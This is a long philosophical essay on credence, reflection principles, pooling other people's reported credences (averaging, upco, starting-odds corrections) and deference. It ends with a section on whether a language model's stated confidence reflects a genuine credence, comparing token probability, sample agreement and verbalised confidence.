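So she thinks that a credence of 1 is certainly not too low and is probably too high. She is making no mistake about H, although she seems to be admitting overconfidence. Her evidence supports a credence of exactly 2/3 in H only when the hand is at 16 or 18, and H is true in both cases, so learning that the right credence is 2/3 would confirm H.

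If she knows that she always has the credences her evidence supports, she cannot be sure what they are. Anyone who knew her credence in H was exactly 1 could work out that the hand was at 17.

### Deferring to a credence one cannot read

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call an expert's credences "modest" if they assign a probability below 1 to being the expert's credences. The "expert" can be one's evidence, another person or one's later self. Ordinary reflection can't allow for modesty. If someone supposes that she will have a particular set of credences at breakfast, then on that supposition she must be certain that she will have them. Reflection tells her to adopt those same credences on that supposition, but if they are modest, they assign a probability below 1 to her having them.

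Elga's revised principle, from 2013, repairs this by adding the missing information. Supposing that her breakfast credences will be P1, she should think what P1 would think on learning that it was her credence function:

P(A | I have P1) = P1(A | I have P1).

The principle has the same form as the one Ned Hall and David Lewis proposed for objective chance in 1994. Dorst and colleagues call it New Reflection and accept it as a necessary condition for deference, but they object that it is too weak. It restricts only what the expert would think without her modesty, so it allows a person to "defer" to credences she knows will be misleading.

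They start from a principle that Dorst proposed in 2020, now called Simple Trust. If she learns that her later credence in A is at least t, her own credence in A should be at least t:

P(A | later credence in A is at least t) ≥ t.

A matching rule holds for "at most t". Under Simple Trust, she can end up more confident than the expert, because learning that the expert is confident may itself be further evidence for A.

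The next table applies the three principles to the reversed barometer and to a helpful case, with numbers from Dorst and colleagues. In the helpful case, the woman's breakfast credence in rain will be 0.9 if it is going to rain and 0.2 if it is not, and her Friday credence is 0.5. In both cases she knows how her breakfast credence depends on the weather, but at breakfast she can't tell exactly what that credence is.

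| Friday credence in rain, given a breakfast credence of 0.9 | Helpful case | Reversed barometer |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | 1 | 0 |
| What reflection requires | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| What New Reflection requires | 1 | 0 |
| What Simple Trust requires | At least 0.9 | At least 0.9 |

Reflection rejects both cases and New Reflection accepts both. Only Simple Trust accepts the first and rejects the second.

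The principles require different amounts of self-knowledge. Reflection gives her an exact number if she knows her later credence exactly, but it assumes that she will recognise that credence when she has it. To use New Reflection, she has to suppose a complete set of credences and work out what they would imply about the world once she knew she had them. With Simple Trust, she only needs to know that she is "at least 80% sure" to infer that the probability is at least 0.8. The helpful case shows that she cannot combine the "at least" and "at most" rules to get exact agreement.

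The woman can also gain new evidence by noticing her own confidence. In the earlier examples she was already certain of R at breakfast, so conditioning on R again would have counted it twice. In the helpful case she has a credence of 0.9 in rain but is only 0.9 sure that this is her credence. If a friend establishes her credence by offering her bets, she should become certain of rain.

Simple Trust is still too weak for some decisions. Dorst and colleagues construct a case in which a person gives three possibilities credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. A bet would win her $29 in the first, lose her $3 in the second and lose her $13 in the third, so she expects to lose 26 cents. Yet she would accept the bet with any of the three posteriors she might have. She satisfies Simple Trust, and even a stronger version for conditional credences, but she should not want her later self to decide for her.

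Their own principle, Total Trust, extends the rule from credences to estimates of any quantity. If she learns that her later self's estimate of a quantity is at least t, her own estimate should be at least t. They prove that this holds exactly when she would rather use her later self's credences than her own in every possible decision. Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting her later self's estimates to be more accurate than her own, provided one accepts a wide range of accuracy measures.

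Dorst and colleagues also show that Total Trust requires the prior to be an average of the posteriors, so every shift that satisfies Total Trust passes Huttegger's test. The anti-experts pass Huttegger's test but violate Total Trust. On this account, a change can be genuine learning even if the person will not know exactly what her new credences are.

The simple clock violates Simple Trust. Let A be "the hand is at an even minute". If the hand is at 17, two of the three positions the viewer can't rule out are even, so her credence in A is 2/3. If it is at 18, two of the three are odd, so her credence in A is 1/3. Whatever the time, she is an anti-expert about A, because her credence in it is higher when it is false than when it is true.

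### Must evidence form a partition?

This result may count against the description of the clock. The viewer's possible pieces of evidence do not form a partition, because they overlap. For example, "16, 17 or 18" and "17, 18 or 19" are both true if the hand is at 17. Evidence also overlaps in another common example, in which a man at the door may be an old friend or a stranger. The observer knows if he is the friend, but if he is a stranger, her evidence leaves both possibilities open.

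Those who accept such cases are usually externalists about evidence, who think that people cannot always tell what their evidence is. Salow argues for the opposing "access" principle, on which a person's evidence entails, for any proposition, whether or not it is part of her evidence. If this principle holds and evidence is always true, two different bodies of evidence can never both be true, so the possible bodies of evidence form a partition.

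Salow's argument concerns people who would like to believe something whether or not it is true, and who might try to inquire in a way they expect to favour it. Derek Parfit thought this was possible, for instance by reading only books by believers in God. Salow answers that an inquirer who knows how she selected her evidence has already allowed for the selection. A juror who has heard only the prosecution should keep an open mind, because she expected a one-sided case. The evidence moves her only if it is stronger or weaker than she expected.

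But if the simple description of the clock were right, biased inquiry would be easy. Suppose someone wants to believe that her colleagues like her, and has credence 0.5 that they do. A friend who knows the truth agrees to set the clock to 17 past if they like her, and to 16 or 18 past if they don't, with a coin toss deciding which. She then looks at the clock from across the room.

- If her colleagues like her, the hand is at 17. She can't rule out 16 or 18, and her credence stays at 0.5.
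- If they don't, the hand is at 16 or 18. She can rule out the position two minutes away, and her credence that they like her rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3.

Her confidence cannot fall, and it rises only if they dislike her. She knows about the arrangement and forgets nothing. It is hard to believe that anybody could get evidence of their popularity this way. Salow argues that the problem is general, and that the access principle holds if and only if biased inquiry is impossible.

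A second argument comes from accuracy. According to Huttegger, Miriam Schoenfield showed in 2017 that conditionalising maximises expected accuracy if the evidence forms a partition, but not in general. In the clock case, for example, the viewer's credence that the minute is even is 0.5 before she looks, so its squared difference from the truth is 0.25. Afterwards, her credence in the false answer is always 2/3, so the squared difference rises to 4/9, or about 0.44. Gallow similarly showed in 2019 that conditioning on overlapping evidence exposes a person to sure losses.

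Huttegger adds that Schoenfield proposes a conception of evidence that restores the partition. One way to restore it is to use propositions about which evidence one has. "My evidence is that it is 16, 17 or 18 past" is true only when the hand is at 17, so such propositions can't overlap. But a viewer who conditioned on the true one would know the exact time, and the externalist will object that she can't know this from across the room.

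Externalists can also question the standards behind these arguments. Huttegger concedes that someone might sooner drop expected accuracy or coherence over time as requirements than give up overlapping evidence, and he does not consider his own case for partitions decisive. Dorst and colleagues doubt that some of the betting arguments show irrationality. In those arguments, the price a person pays for a bet depends on credences she cannot identify, so her options vary with her situation. If the options stay fixed, nobody can exploit a person who satisfies Total Trust.

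The helpful case also raises a problem for the definition of bias given by Salow, one of the paper's authors. The woman's expected breakfast credence in rain is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, compared with 0.5 on Friday. If these credences match her evidence, looking at the sky is biased towards rain by his definition. Yet her breakfast credence is closer to the truth than her Friday credence whether or not it rains, so she would be foolish not to look.

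In *Elusive Externalism*, Salow offers a compromise on which the access principle has counterexamples, but rational people can never suspect that they are in one. Nobody could then use the clock to plan a biased inquiry, because planning one requires that suspicion. The drawback is that a viewer who knows her eyesight is imperfect still cannot rationally suspect that she has misjudged her own evidence.

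McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, rejects Christensen and Elga's use of the clock. He argues that ideal agents are subject to random but not systematic error, and that both authors ignore this. The simple clock has no random error, because the three positions left open are always centred on the true one.

Suppose instead that the viewer gets an impression of a single position, which is equally likely to be the true one or either of its neighbours. Her posteriors are the same as with the original clock, so after an impression of 17 past she gives 1/3 each to 16, 17 and 18. But the impressions form a partition, and if she knows which one she had, she knows her own credences and reflection holds. When she has an impression of 17, the minute is even two-thirds of the time, so her credence of 2/3 in an even minute is correct. By Huttegger's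 theorem, a model of this kind must exist for these posteriors. An externalist can reply that the viewer may be no better at telling an impression of 17 from an impression of 18 than at telling the positions apart.

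## How does another party's reported credence become evidence?

The woman in the match example usually learns nothing by noticing her own credence at breakfast, because she already knows what it is. But she does learn something when her neighbour says that he is 90% sure of rain, because he may have heard a forecast that she missed.

She can treat his report as an event, like a siren or a dark cloud, and conditionalise on it. Let S be "the neighbour says 90%". The odds on a proposition are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is

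P(E|S)/P(not-E|S) = P(E)/P(not-E) × P(S|E)/P(S|not-E).

The last fraction is the report's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if it rains than if it stays dry. Suppose the neighbour says 90% on 45 of every 100 wet days and on 9 of every 100 dry days. The ratio is then 5. If the woman's credence in rain was 0.5, the report raises her odds from 1 to 5 and her credence to 0.83. If her credence was 0.2, the report raises her odds from 1/4 to 5/4 and her credence to 0.56.

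The calculation requires only that the neighbour's reports vary with the weather, so he need not be rational. He may get his 90% from an aching knee, and he may incoherently also have a 30% credence that it will stay dry. He could hang out a red towel instead of giving a number. If he says 90% equally often on wet and dry days, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she should ignore the report.

If someone says he is confident of rain more often on dry days than on wet days, his confidence is evidence against rain. In the reversed barometer example, a friend who knew the pattern could ask the woman for her credence every morning and always be right about the weather.

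### Averaging and multiplying

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, accept that conditionalising on the report is correct for anyone who has the necessary conditional credences. They doubt that many people do, because the number of combinations to consider grows so fast. If a person distinguishes four possibilities and her friend's credences in them come in multiples of 0.25, the friend could have 35 different sets of credences, so she needs opinions about 140 combinations of a possibility and a set of credences. With two friends whose credences come in multiples of 0.1, there are more than 300,000 combinations. People therefore look for a simple rule that takes two credences and returns a third.

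Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Jeffrey Pooling*, compare two rules for responding to another person's reported credence. A voter is 40% confident that Candidate X will win an election. He then reads that a columnist he considers as competent and well informed as himself puts the probability at 80%. Linear pooling, the obvious compromise, averages the two figures and gives 60%.

The other rule is upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". It multiplies the voter's odds by the columnist's odds. His are 2/3 and hers are 4, so his new odds are 8/3, or a credence of about 73%. If p is his credence and q is hers, the rule is

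new credence = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Easwaran and colleagues trace this formula to an 1857 article by George Boole on testimony.

Some of the literature on pooling is about a different task, resolving a disagreement into a single set of opinions. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* (2024) surveys linear, multiplicative and other rules for doing this. A committee that has to publish one figure may have good reasons to average. The voter, however, wants to use the columnist's 80% as evidence about the election, and averaging is right for that purpose only if it comes close to the result of conditionalising.

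### From the election to other matters

The voter also has opinions about things the columnist did not mention, such as whether his party will win a majority. Suppose his credence in a majority is 0.7 if X wins and 0.2 if X loses, which makes it 0.40 overall. Pettigrew and Weisberg propose that he first combine his credence in X's victory with the columnist's, then use Jeffrey's rule to update his other credences. With upco as the first step, his credence in a majority becomes 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.27, or about 0.56. With averaging, it becomes 0.50.

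The two steps give the same result as conditionalising on the report if two conditions hold. The first step must give the same credence in X's victory as conditionalising would, and the partition "X wins" and "X loses" must screen off the report from a majority. The proof is the earlier derivation of Jeffrey's rule, with the columnist's report in place of R.

Screening off would fail if the columnist were confident because she had seen national polls showing a swing to the party. Even if the voter knew that X would win, her 80% would still make him more hopeful about the party's chances in other seats. As with the storm warning, he would need a finer partition that includes the swing.

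A partition can also be too fine for the first step. Easwaran and colleagues imagine a hiker who is with Hilary Putnam when they see an odd tree. Putnam, a philosopher, admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech. The hiker's credences are 0.6 for beech, 0.1 for elm, 0.1 for fir and 0.2 for spruce. Putnam's are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. If she applies upco to all four, she ends up thinking a fir more likely than a spruce, even though Putnam probably can't tell those apart either.

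She does better to combine only their credences in "deciduous", which are 0.7 and 0.6. The combined credence is 0.78, and Jeffrey's rule then gives her 0.67 for beech, 0.11 for elm, 0.07 for fir and 0.15 for spruce. Spruce is twice as likely as fir, as it was before she asked him. This method is right if Putnam's opinion depends on the kind of tree only through whether it is deciduous or coniferous.

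### Does the order of sources matter?

Suppose the voter reads a second column, which gives Candidate Y a 60% chance of winning another seat. The next table uses Pettigrew and Weisberg's numbers and applies upco in the first step and Jeffrey's rule in the second.

| Possibility | Before reading | After the column on X only | After the column on Y only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y both win | 3/10 | 6/11 | 9/25 | 18/29 |
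| X wins, Y loses | 1/10 | 2/11 | 2/25 | 4/29 |
| X loses, Y wins | 2/10 | 1/11 | 6/25 | 3/29 |
| Both lose | 4/10 | 2/11 | 8/25 | 4/29 |

The last column is the same whichever article he reads first. His credences start in the proportions 3 : 1 : 2 : 4. Reading the article on X multiplies these by 8, 8, 2 and 2, since its author gives X 8 chances in 10 of winning and 2 of losing. Reading the article on Y multiplies them by 6, 4, 6 and 4. The order doesn't affect the product, so he ends with 18 : 4 : 3 : 4.

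If he averages instead, his final credences depend on the order in which he reads the two columns. Reading about X first leaves him with credences of 0.603 in X and 0.592 in Y, while reading about Y first leaves him with 0.610 in X and 0.627 in Y.

Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that upco is the only rule with four further properties that always makes the order irrelevant:

- Monotonicity: if one party is at 50%, the result rises with the other party's credence.
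- Uniformity preservation: if both parties are at 50%, the result is 50%.
- Continuity: the result does not jump when one of the credences changes smoothly.
- Symmetry: swapping the two credences changes nothing.

Their proof builds on Carl Wagner's theorem, which requires each update to multiply the odds by the same factor in both orders. Other rules also meet this requirement. A stubborn voter who ignores every column multiplies his odds by 1 each time, and a contrary one could divide his odds by the columnist's, but symmetry excludes both rules.

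The theorem has less force if the properties don't suit the case. Symmetry's defenders acknowledge that it is wrong when one party knows more. They also describe a pundit who gives a serious opinion if consulted first but takes offence and says something wild if consulted second, so the order of consultation should matter.

The approach also assumes that only the two credences matter. Upco has the same form as Hartry Field's rule for experiences, with the reported odds as the fixed factor, and it has the same weakness. The columnist's 80% multiplies the voter's odds by 4 even if the voter knows that the candidate is the columnist's brother. Pettigrew and Weisberg reply that different circumstances call for different rules, and that theirs is for cases where the assumptions are reasonable. The voter therefore can't use commutativity to determine whether he is in such a case, and has to go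 back to the likelihoods.

### When agreement adds confidence

Easwaran et al. worked out which likelihoods lead to upco. In their simplest example, a colleague rounds her credence to the nearest tenth. If the proposition is true, she reports 0.1 with probability 1/55, 0.2 with probability 2/55, and so on up to 1 with probability 10/55. If it is false, the probabilities are reversed, falling from 10/55 for a report of 0 to 0 for a report of 1. A report of 0.8 then has a likelihood ratio of (8/55)/(2/55) = 4, which equals the reported odds.

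Many other likelihoods have the same ratios. The colleague may hardly ever report anything other than 0.5, as long as a report of 0.8 is four times as probable if the proposition is true as if it is false. In every case, upco fits a reporter who would be calibrated if half the propositions she assessed were true. For example, if half of all days were wet and she reported 0.8 four times as often on wet days as on dry ones, it would rain on 80% of the days she reported it.

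With these likelihoods, two people who agree should both become more confident than either was. Easwaran and colleagues call this synergy. In an example they take from David Christensen, a doctor who is 0.97 confident of the right dose for a patient asks an equally qualified colleague, who independently reaches 0.96. Averaging the two credences would make the first doctor less confident, even though her colleague agrees with her. Upco instead multiplies their odds, about 32 to 1 and 24 to 1, which gives a credence of more than 0.998.

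In another of their examples, two spectators at a horse race are each 0.8 confident that Horse A won. Upco raises both credences to 0.94, but the argument for some increase does not depend on upco. If a spectator is more likely to report 0.8 when A has won than when A has lost, the likelihood ratio of her report is above 1, so it raises the other's credence even if that credence was already 0.8. Averaging would leave both credences at 0.8, as if neither spectator had heard the other's report.

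If jurors are each 80% reliable and err independently, ten unanimous votes for a verdict support it exactly as strongly as 1,010 votes for it and 1,000 against. Only the difference between votes for and against matters, because each vote against cancels one vote in favour.

### The die

Upco gives the wrong answer when two people each say that the probability of a six on the next roll of a fair die is 1/6. Each has odds of 1/5, so if one of them applies upco to the other's report, she multiplies the two odds and gets 1/25, which is a credence of 1/26. Both should stay at 1/6, because neither has learned anything about the roll from the other.

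One reply is that they used the wrong partition. If each reports a credence of 1/6 in each of the six faces, upco changes nothing, because it multiplies the credence in every face by the same number. Easwaran and colleagues show that upco has no effect whenever the reporter spreads her credence equally over the partition.

The reply works because a die has six similar faces. It helps less in another of their cases, where three friends in southern California plan a day at the beach. They all know that four days in five there are sunny, and none of them has any other evidence about the weather that day. If each reports 0.8 and one of them applies upco, her credence in sunshine still rises to 64/65.

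Another reply is geometric pooling, which multiplies the odds and then takes the square root. It avoids the mistake with the die, keeping the two people at 1/6, by never counting agreement as evidence. It therefore also keeps the spectators at 0.8. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two arguments for the rule, object to one and propose amending the other.

A better answer is to ask where the reporter started. Suppose she had some odds on E before she learned F, and that she then conditionalised on F:

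1. Reported odds = starting odds × P(F|E)/P(F|not-E)
2. P(F|E)/P(F|not-E) = reported odds / starting odds

The ratio on the left of line 2 is the strength of her evidence. A listener can work it out without knowing what F was. If he agrees with her about how probable F was in each case, and his own evidence is independent of F given E and given not-E, he should multiply his odds by the same ratio. So

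**likelihood ratio of the report = reported odds / starting odds.**

For the die, this ratio is (1/5)/(1/5) = 1, so neither person changes their credence. Now suppose that after the roll one of them glimpses the die and sees only that the number is even. She reports a credence of 1/3 in a six, or odds of 1/2. The ratio is now (1/2)/(1/5) = 2.5, so the other person raises his credence from 1/6 to 1/3, as he would if he had also seen that the number was even. Upco would have lowered his credence to 1/11.

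Upco is the special case in which the reporter started at 50%. Uniformity preservation is the property that fails for the die. If two people are both at 50% on a six, and one of them started at 1/6, the other should change her credence, because the first must have seen evidence. Dividing each source's reported odds by its starting odds still makes the order of sources irrelevant, as long as those starting odds stay fixed. The theorem does not rule out this method, because it covers only rules that take just two credences, and this one also uses the starting odds.

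Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, prove a general version of the result for partitions of any size. They illustrate it with two friends who have no initial opinion about the bias of a coin. Each tosses it 20 times in private, and one gets 5 heads while the other gets 15. If they average their opinions, they will think the coin is probably biased one way or the other, with a fair coin less likely than either. If they multiply them, they will think the coin is probably close to fair, as somebody would after seeing 20 heads in 40 tosses. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, credit Franz Dietrich with showing in 2010 that upco adds the other party's evidence to one's own in this way.

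The formula also applies to a reporter whose reasoning is unknown, provided she is calibrated. Suppose it rains in a city on one day in ten, and on half of the days for which a forecaster says 50%. The base rate gives starting odds on rain of 1/9. After she says 50%, the odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio of her report is 9. Upco would treat her 50% as no evidence, but somebody who knows only the base rate should move from 10% to 50% on hearing it.

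If the reporter is neither calibrated nor a careful reasoner, the starting odds can still serve as a correction. Easwaran and colleagues describe a basketball fan who is too optimistic about her team. A friend might decide that her "60%" is evidence neither for nor against a win, which makes 60% her "break-even point", and divide her later reported odds by 1.5. This is only a rough adjustment, because the fan may exaggerate more on some days than on others. A record of how often she gave each figure before wins and before losses would be more reliable.

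### Deferring to an expert

To defer to somebody is to adopt her credence as one's own:

P(E | she reports q) = q.

Under Reflection, a person should defer in this way to her own later credence. By the starting-odds formula, a listener should defer to somebody else if his odds equal the reporter's starting odds, because the two then cancel and his new odds are the ones she reports.

A listener should adopt a speaker's reported credence as his own when the two started with the same information and agreed, and only the speaker has learned more since. If the listener also has evidence that the speaker lacks, deferring to her would mean ignoring that evidence.

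The next table shows how much depends on the starting point. The voter is at 40% and the columnist reports 80% in every row.

| Where the columnist started | Likelihood ratio of her report | Voter's new credence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 91% |
| 40% | 6 | 80% |
| 50% | 4 | 73% |
| 64% | 2.25 | 60% |
| 80% | 1 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.44 | 23% |

The second row is deference and the third is upco. They agree only when the listener's own credence is 50%. Averaging gives the right answer in the fourth row only by coincidence, because an average doesn't take into account that the columnist began at 64%. In the last row, her 80% is evidence against the candidate, because whatever she learned made her less confident.

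Deference becomes harder with two experts. A natural policy is to adopt either expert's opinion if it is the only one heard, and to average the two if they differ. Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera proved in 1995 that a person can follow this policy consistently only if she is certain that the experts will never differ.

To see why, let q and r be the experts' reports, and let H be 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. Write Av for the average value she expects:

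1. Av(Hq) = Av(q²), because she defers to the first expert when she hears q alone.
2. Av(Hq) = Av(q²)/2 + Av(qr)/2, because on hearing both she would expect H to be (q + r)/2.
3. So Av(q²) = Av(qr), and by the same argument Av(r²) = Av(qr).
4. So Av((q − r)²) = Av(q²) + Av(r²) − 2 × Av(qr) = 0.

A square is never negative, so its average can be zero only if she is certain that q and r are equal. According to Pettigrew and Weisberg, Snow Zhang has extended the result to every rule whose result always lies strictly between two different reports, at least when there are finitely many possibilities.

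Multiplication avoids the problem because its result can lie outside the range of the two reports. Suppose three people agree on 0.7, and two of them look for evidence separately. Each comes back at 0.8. Their odds have gone from 7/3 to 4, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 12/7. The third person should multiply her odds by both ratios, which gives 48/7, or a credence of about 0.87. She would have been right to adopt 0.8 if she had heard only one report, but hearing both gives her more evidence than either of the others has.

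### What if one has no priors for the report?

A listener may have no prior credences about a particular stranger's credences. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of meeting a professor from a distant university whom the listener didn't know existed. Pettigrew and Weisberg also give missing priors as a reason for using a simple rule instead of conditionalising.

But upco still uses a likelihood ratio, the one that fits a reporter who started at 50%. Somebody who uses upco because he has no opinion about the reporter is therefore acting as if he thought she started there. The starting-odds formula requires more of its user, who has to estimate the credence the professor would have reported before she looked into the question. But that one number is much easier to estimate than a probability for everything she might say.

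If the voter can't estimate the columnist's prior, he can leave it out and use upco to multiply their present odds. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that this gives the same result as combining the two parties' priors by upco and then conditionalising on all the evidence. If he started at 50% and she started at 60%, he therefore reasons as if he had started at 60% too. He may want this if her prior reflects long experience of similar elections, but not if it reflects her hopes.

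We may be as unsure of a stranger's reliability as of her starting point. Suppose the voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the columnist's reports follow the simple likelihoods above and a 50% chance that she picks one of the eleven figures from 0% to 100% at random. A report of 80% then has a probability of 6.5/55 if X wins and 3.5/55 if X loses. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 13/7, and his credence rises only to 55%. So ignorance about a source calls for a smaller change than upco gives, and in this case smaller even than averaging would give.

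### Sources who share evidence

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several reports is correct only if the reports are independent given E and given not-E. Suppose the voter and two columnists all initially gave Candidate X a 50% chance. The columnists then read the same poll, and each reports 80%. If the voter multiplies his odds by 4 twice, he reaches 94%. But he learns from the second report only that another person has read the poll, so he should stop at 80%.

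Easwaran and colleagues address this by changing the starting odds. Each columnist's starting odds should reflect all the evidence the sources share, so here they are the odds after the poll. Once the voter has counted the poll, both reports have a ratio of 4/4 = 1. If one columnist had also interviewed local campaigners and reported 90%, her report would have a ratio of 9/4, which reflects only the interviews.

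Sources can also come to share evidence by talking. Suppose three people have credences of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. If the first hears from the other two before they have talked to each other, she moves to 0.9 under upco. But if those two have already shared their credences and moved to 0.69, she moves to 0.95, because each of their reports now includes the other's evidence. Easwaran and colleagues correct this by raising each report's odds to the power of 1/2, so that the two reports together count as one. The same method can represent partial dependence, such as when five sources should count as only three. Easwaran and colleagues leave open whether any simple formula can handle dependent sources in general.

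Reports based on the same evidence can still have independent errors. In an example from Christensen, friends split a restaurant bill, and each works out the shares in her head. They have all seen the same total, but any of them could slip in the arithmetic, and one person's slip does not make another's more likely. If two of them independently arrive at $43, both should become more confident, as if they had separate evidence.

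Reports based on separate evidence may still not be independent. Suppose a die is rolled, and Ann sees only that the number is even while Ben sees only that it is above three. Each reports a credence of 1/3 in a six, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 2.5. A third person who starts with odds of 1/5 and multiplies them by both ratios gets odds of 5/4, or a credence of 0.56. But the two observations together leave only four and six, so the correct credence is 0.5.

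The problem is that "not a six" covers five faces. Given that the number is not a six, the probability that it is even is 2/5, and the probability that it is above three is also 2/5, but the probability that it is both is 1/5, which is more than 2/5 × 2/5. If Ann and Ben report their credences in all six faces, the listener can multiply face by face and get 0.5.

The relevant partition may also concern something other than the event itself. Suppose two people draw a coin from an urn in which some coins are fair and the rest have a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Each has separate evidence about the mixture and reports a credence of 0.6 in heads. Upco combines these reports into 0.69, which cannot be right because no coin in the urn has a chance of heads above 2/3.

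Easwaran and colleagues point out that these reports depend only on the bias, which screens them off from the result of the toss. A credence of 0.6 in heads corresponds to a credence of 0.6 that the coin is biased. Upco raises the credence in bias to 0.69, so the credence in heads becomes 0.69 × 2/3 + 0.31 × 1/2, or about 0.62. The paper gives 0.63, but its own figures yield 0.62. If both people initially thought the coin was equally likely to be fair or biased, dividing by the starting odds on heads gives roughly the same result, which also rounds to 0.62.

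Sources who meet repeatedly need to remember what they have already told each other. Pettigrew and Weisberg consider two inquirers who gather evidence separately, combine their opinions by upco, and then gather more. When they meet again, both opinions contain all the evidence from the first round, so multiplying them counts it twice. They can divide out the extra count, but only if each remembers the opinion the other held after the first meeting. Pettigrew and Weisberg are unsure whether people can be expected to do this, though people seem to do something similar when they hear an acquaintance repeat an opinion and don't treat it as new evidence.

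## Does a language model's stated confidence report a credence?

When a neighbour says that he is 90% sure of rain, he is normally reporting a credence. A language model can write the same words, but it may have no credence to report. Whether it has one depends partly on how it produces the number.

### What a language model computes

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary will come next.

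Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the steps. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers. It then passes the lists through many layers, each of which updates them to reflect how the tokens relate to one another. At the end it computes a score for each possible next token, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

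probability of token k = exp(xk/T) / sum of exp(xi/T), over all tokens i.

Here xk is the score of token k, and T is the temperature, a setting the user chooses. To produce text, a program picks one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then usually train it further to give answers people rate highly. The first stage rewards plausible continuations and, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, puts no direct pressure on the model to represent the truth.

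Researchers use three main measures of a model's confidence. Keeling and Street illustrate them with the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

- **Token probability.** The researcher asks whether the claim is true or false. If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.75, she attributes a credence of 0.75 to it.
- **Agreement among samples.** She asks 100 times who directed the film. If the model answers "David Fincher" 95 times, she attributes a credence of about 0.95.
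- **Stated confidence.** She asks how confident the model is that Fincher directed the film. If it writes "75%", she attributes a credence of 0.75.

If the answer is a single token and the program samples at random, the share of samples with that answer approaches the token's probability as the number of samples grows. Stated confidence is different, because "75%" is text with its own probability. The model might give "75%" a probability of 0.4 and "90%" a probability of 0.3, but neither 0.4 nor 0.3 is its stated confidence.

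The measures can also disagree in practice. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The model stated near-maximum confidence on almost every trivia question, but its token probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did.

### Keeling and Street's three claims

Keeling and Street's first claim is that researchers who attribute credences to models mean it literally. They consider two other readings. Talk of credences might be shorthand for next-token probabilities, but researchers also attribute credences about films and arithmetic. Or it might refer to useful numbers obtained from a model, whatever produces them. But many researchers say they want a model to be honest about its own internal state, which conflicts with this second reading. Some of them warn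 that a model could be well calibrated merely by imitating a well-calibrated person. The warning makes sense only if they distinguish between the model's credence and the number it gives.

The second claim is that model credences plausibly exist, but the evidence is inconclusive. Keeling and Street take credences to be real mental states that help explain behaviour. They set aside the view, common in economics, that credences are constructs derived from consistent choices, because researchers seldom cite choices as evidence for model credences.

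A model's own reports don't settle whether it has credences, because it is trained to write as people write. Keeling and Street find it more promising to argue that credences best explain what models can do, such as describing a simulated space after moving through it by text commands. But statistical patterns in language might explain these abilities too. Researchers have also trained small classifiers, called probes, that use a model's internal states to predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. This shows that the states contain information about truth, but not that they are beliefs, let alone beliefs that come in degrees. Keeling and Street note that probes could make the same predictions from desires if the strength of those desires happened to correlate with the truth.

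Their third claim is that even if models have credences, all three measures may fail to track them.

The program samples each token at random, so the number that appears is one of several that could have appeared. Keeling and Street conclude that it cannot directly indicate a credence. This argument seems weaker than their others, because the program can instead always choose the most probable token, and the model then states the same number every time. Even with random sampling, the reports would be noisy but not uninformative. The more serious problem is that nobody has shown why the most probable number should match a credence.

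Agreement among samples is a measure of confidence that depends partly on the user's settings. Suppose a model can answer only "Yes" or "No", and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.75 at a temperature of 1, or odds of 3 to 1. Changing the temperature to T raises the odds to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 9 to 1, so about 90 samples in 100 are "Yes". At a temperature of 2 only about 63 are, although what the model learned in training is the same. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, typically 1, and sampling from the full list of tokens. They add that we would still need a reason to think that the resulting frequencies reflect credences.

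**Token probability.** These probabilities attach to tokens, so a researcher needs a rule for deriving credences in propositions from them. Suppose a model answers the question about Fincher with the following probabilities.

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| Other words for yes, such as "Sure" | 0.15 |
| "No" and other words for no | 0.10 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| Irrelevant tokens | 0.08 |

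The simplest rule equates the model's credence with its probability of writing "Yes", which is 0.55. But "Sure" means the same, so a better rule adds the probabilities of the synonyms and gives 0.70. The totals for yes and no then sum to 0.80 rather than 1, so a third rule divides 0.70 by 0.80 and gives 0.875. This ignores "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of writing "Probably" with a 70% chance of writing yes. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

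A multiple-choice format avoids most of the trouble with synonyms, because the only sensible answers are the option numbers, but the model's answers still depend on how the question is worded. People's answers vary with wording too, so some variation is compatible with having a credence, but there must be a limit. If a slight rewording could move a model's answer from 90% to 40%, it would be hard to say which number was its credence.

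### Does a model have beliefs at all?

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe an argument by Cappelen and Dever (2025) that starts from our everyday practice of saying, literally, that models answer questions. Answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so our reasons for saying that a model answers are also reasons for saying that it has beliefs. This argument would give Keeling and Street's second claim more support than they allow. But it supports attributing beliefs in general, and a model could have beliefs without having a degree of confidence that matches the number it writes.

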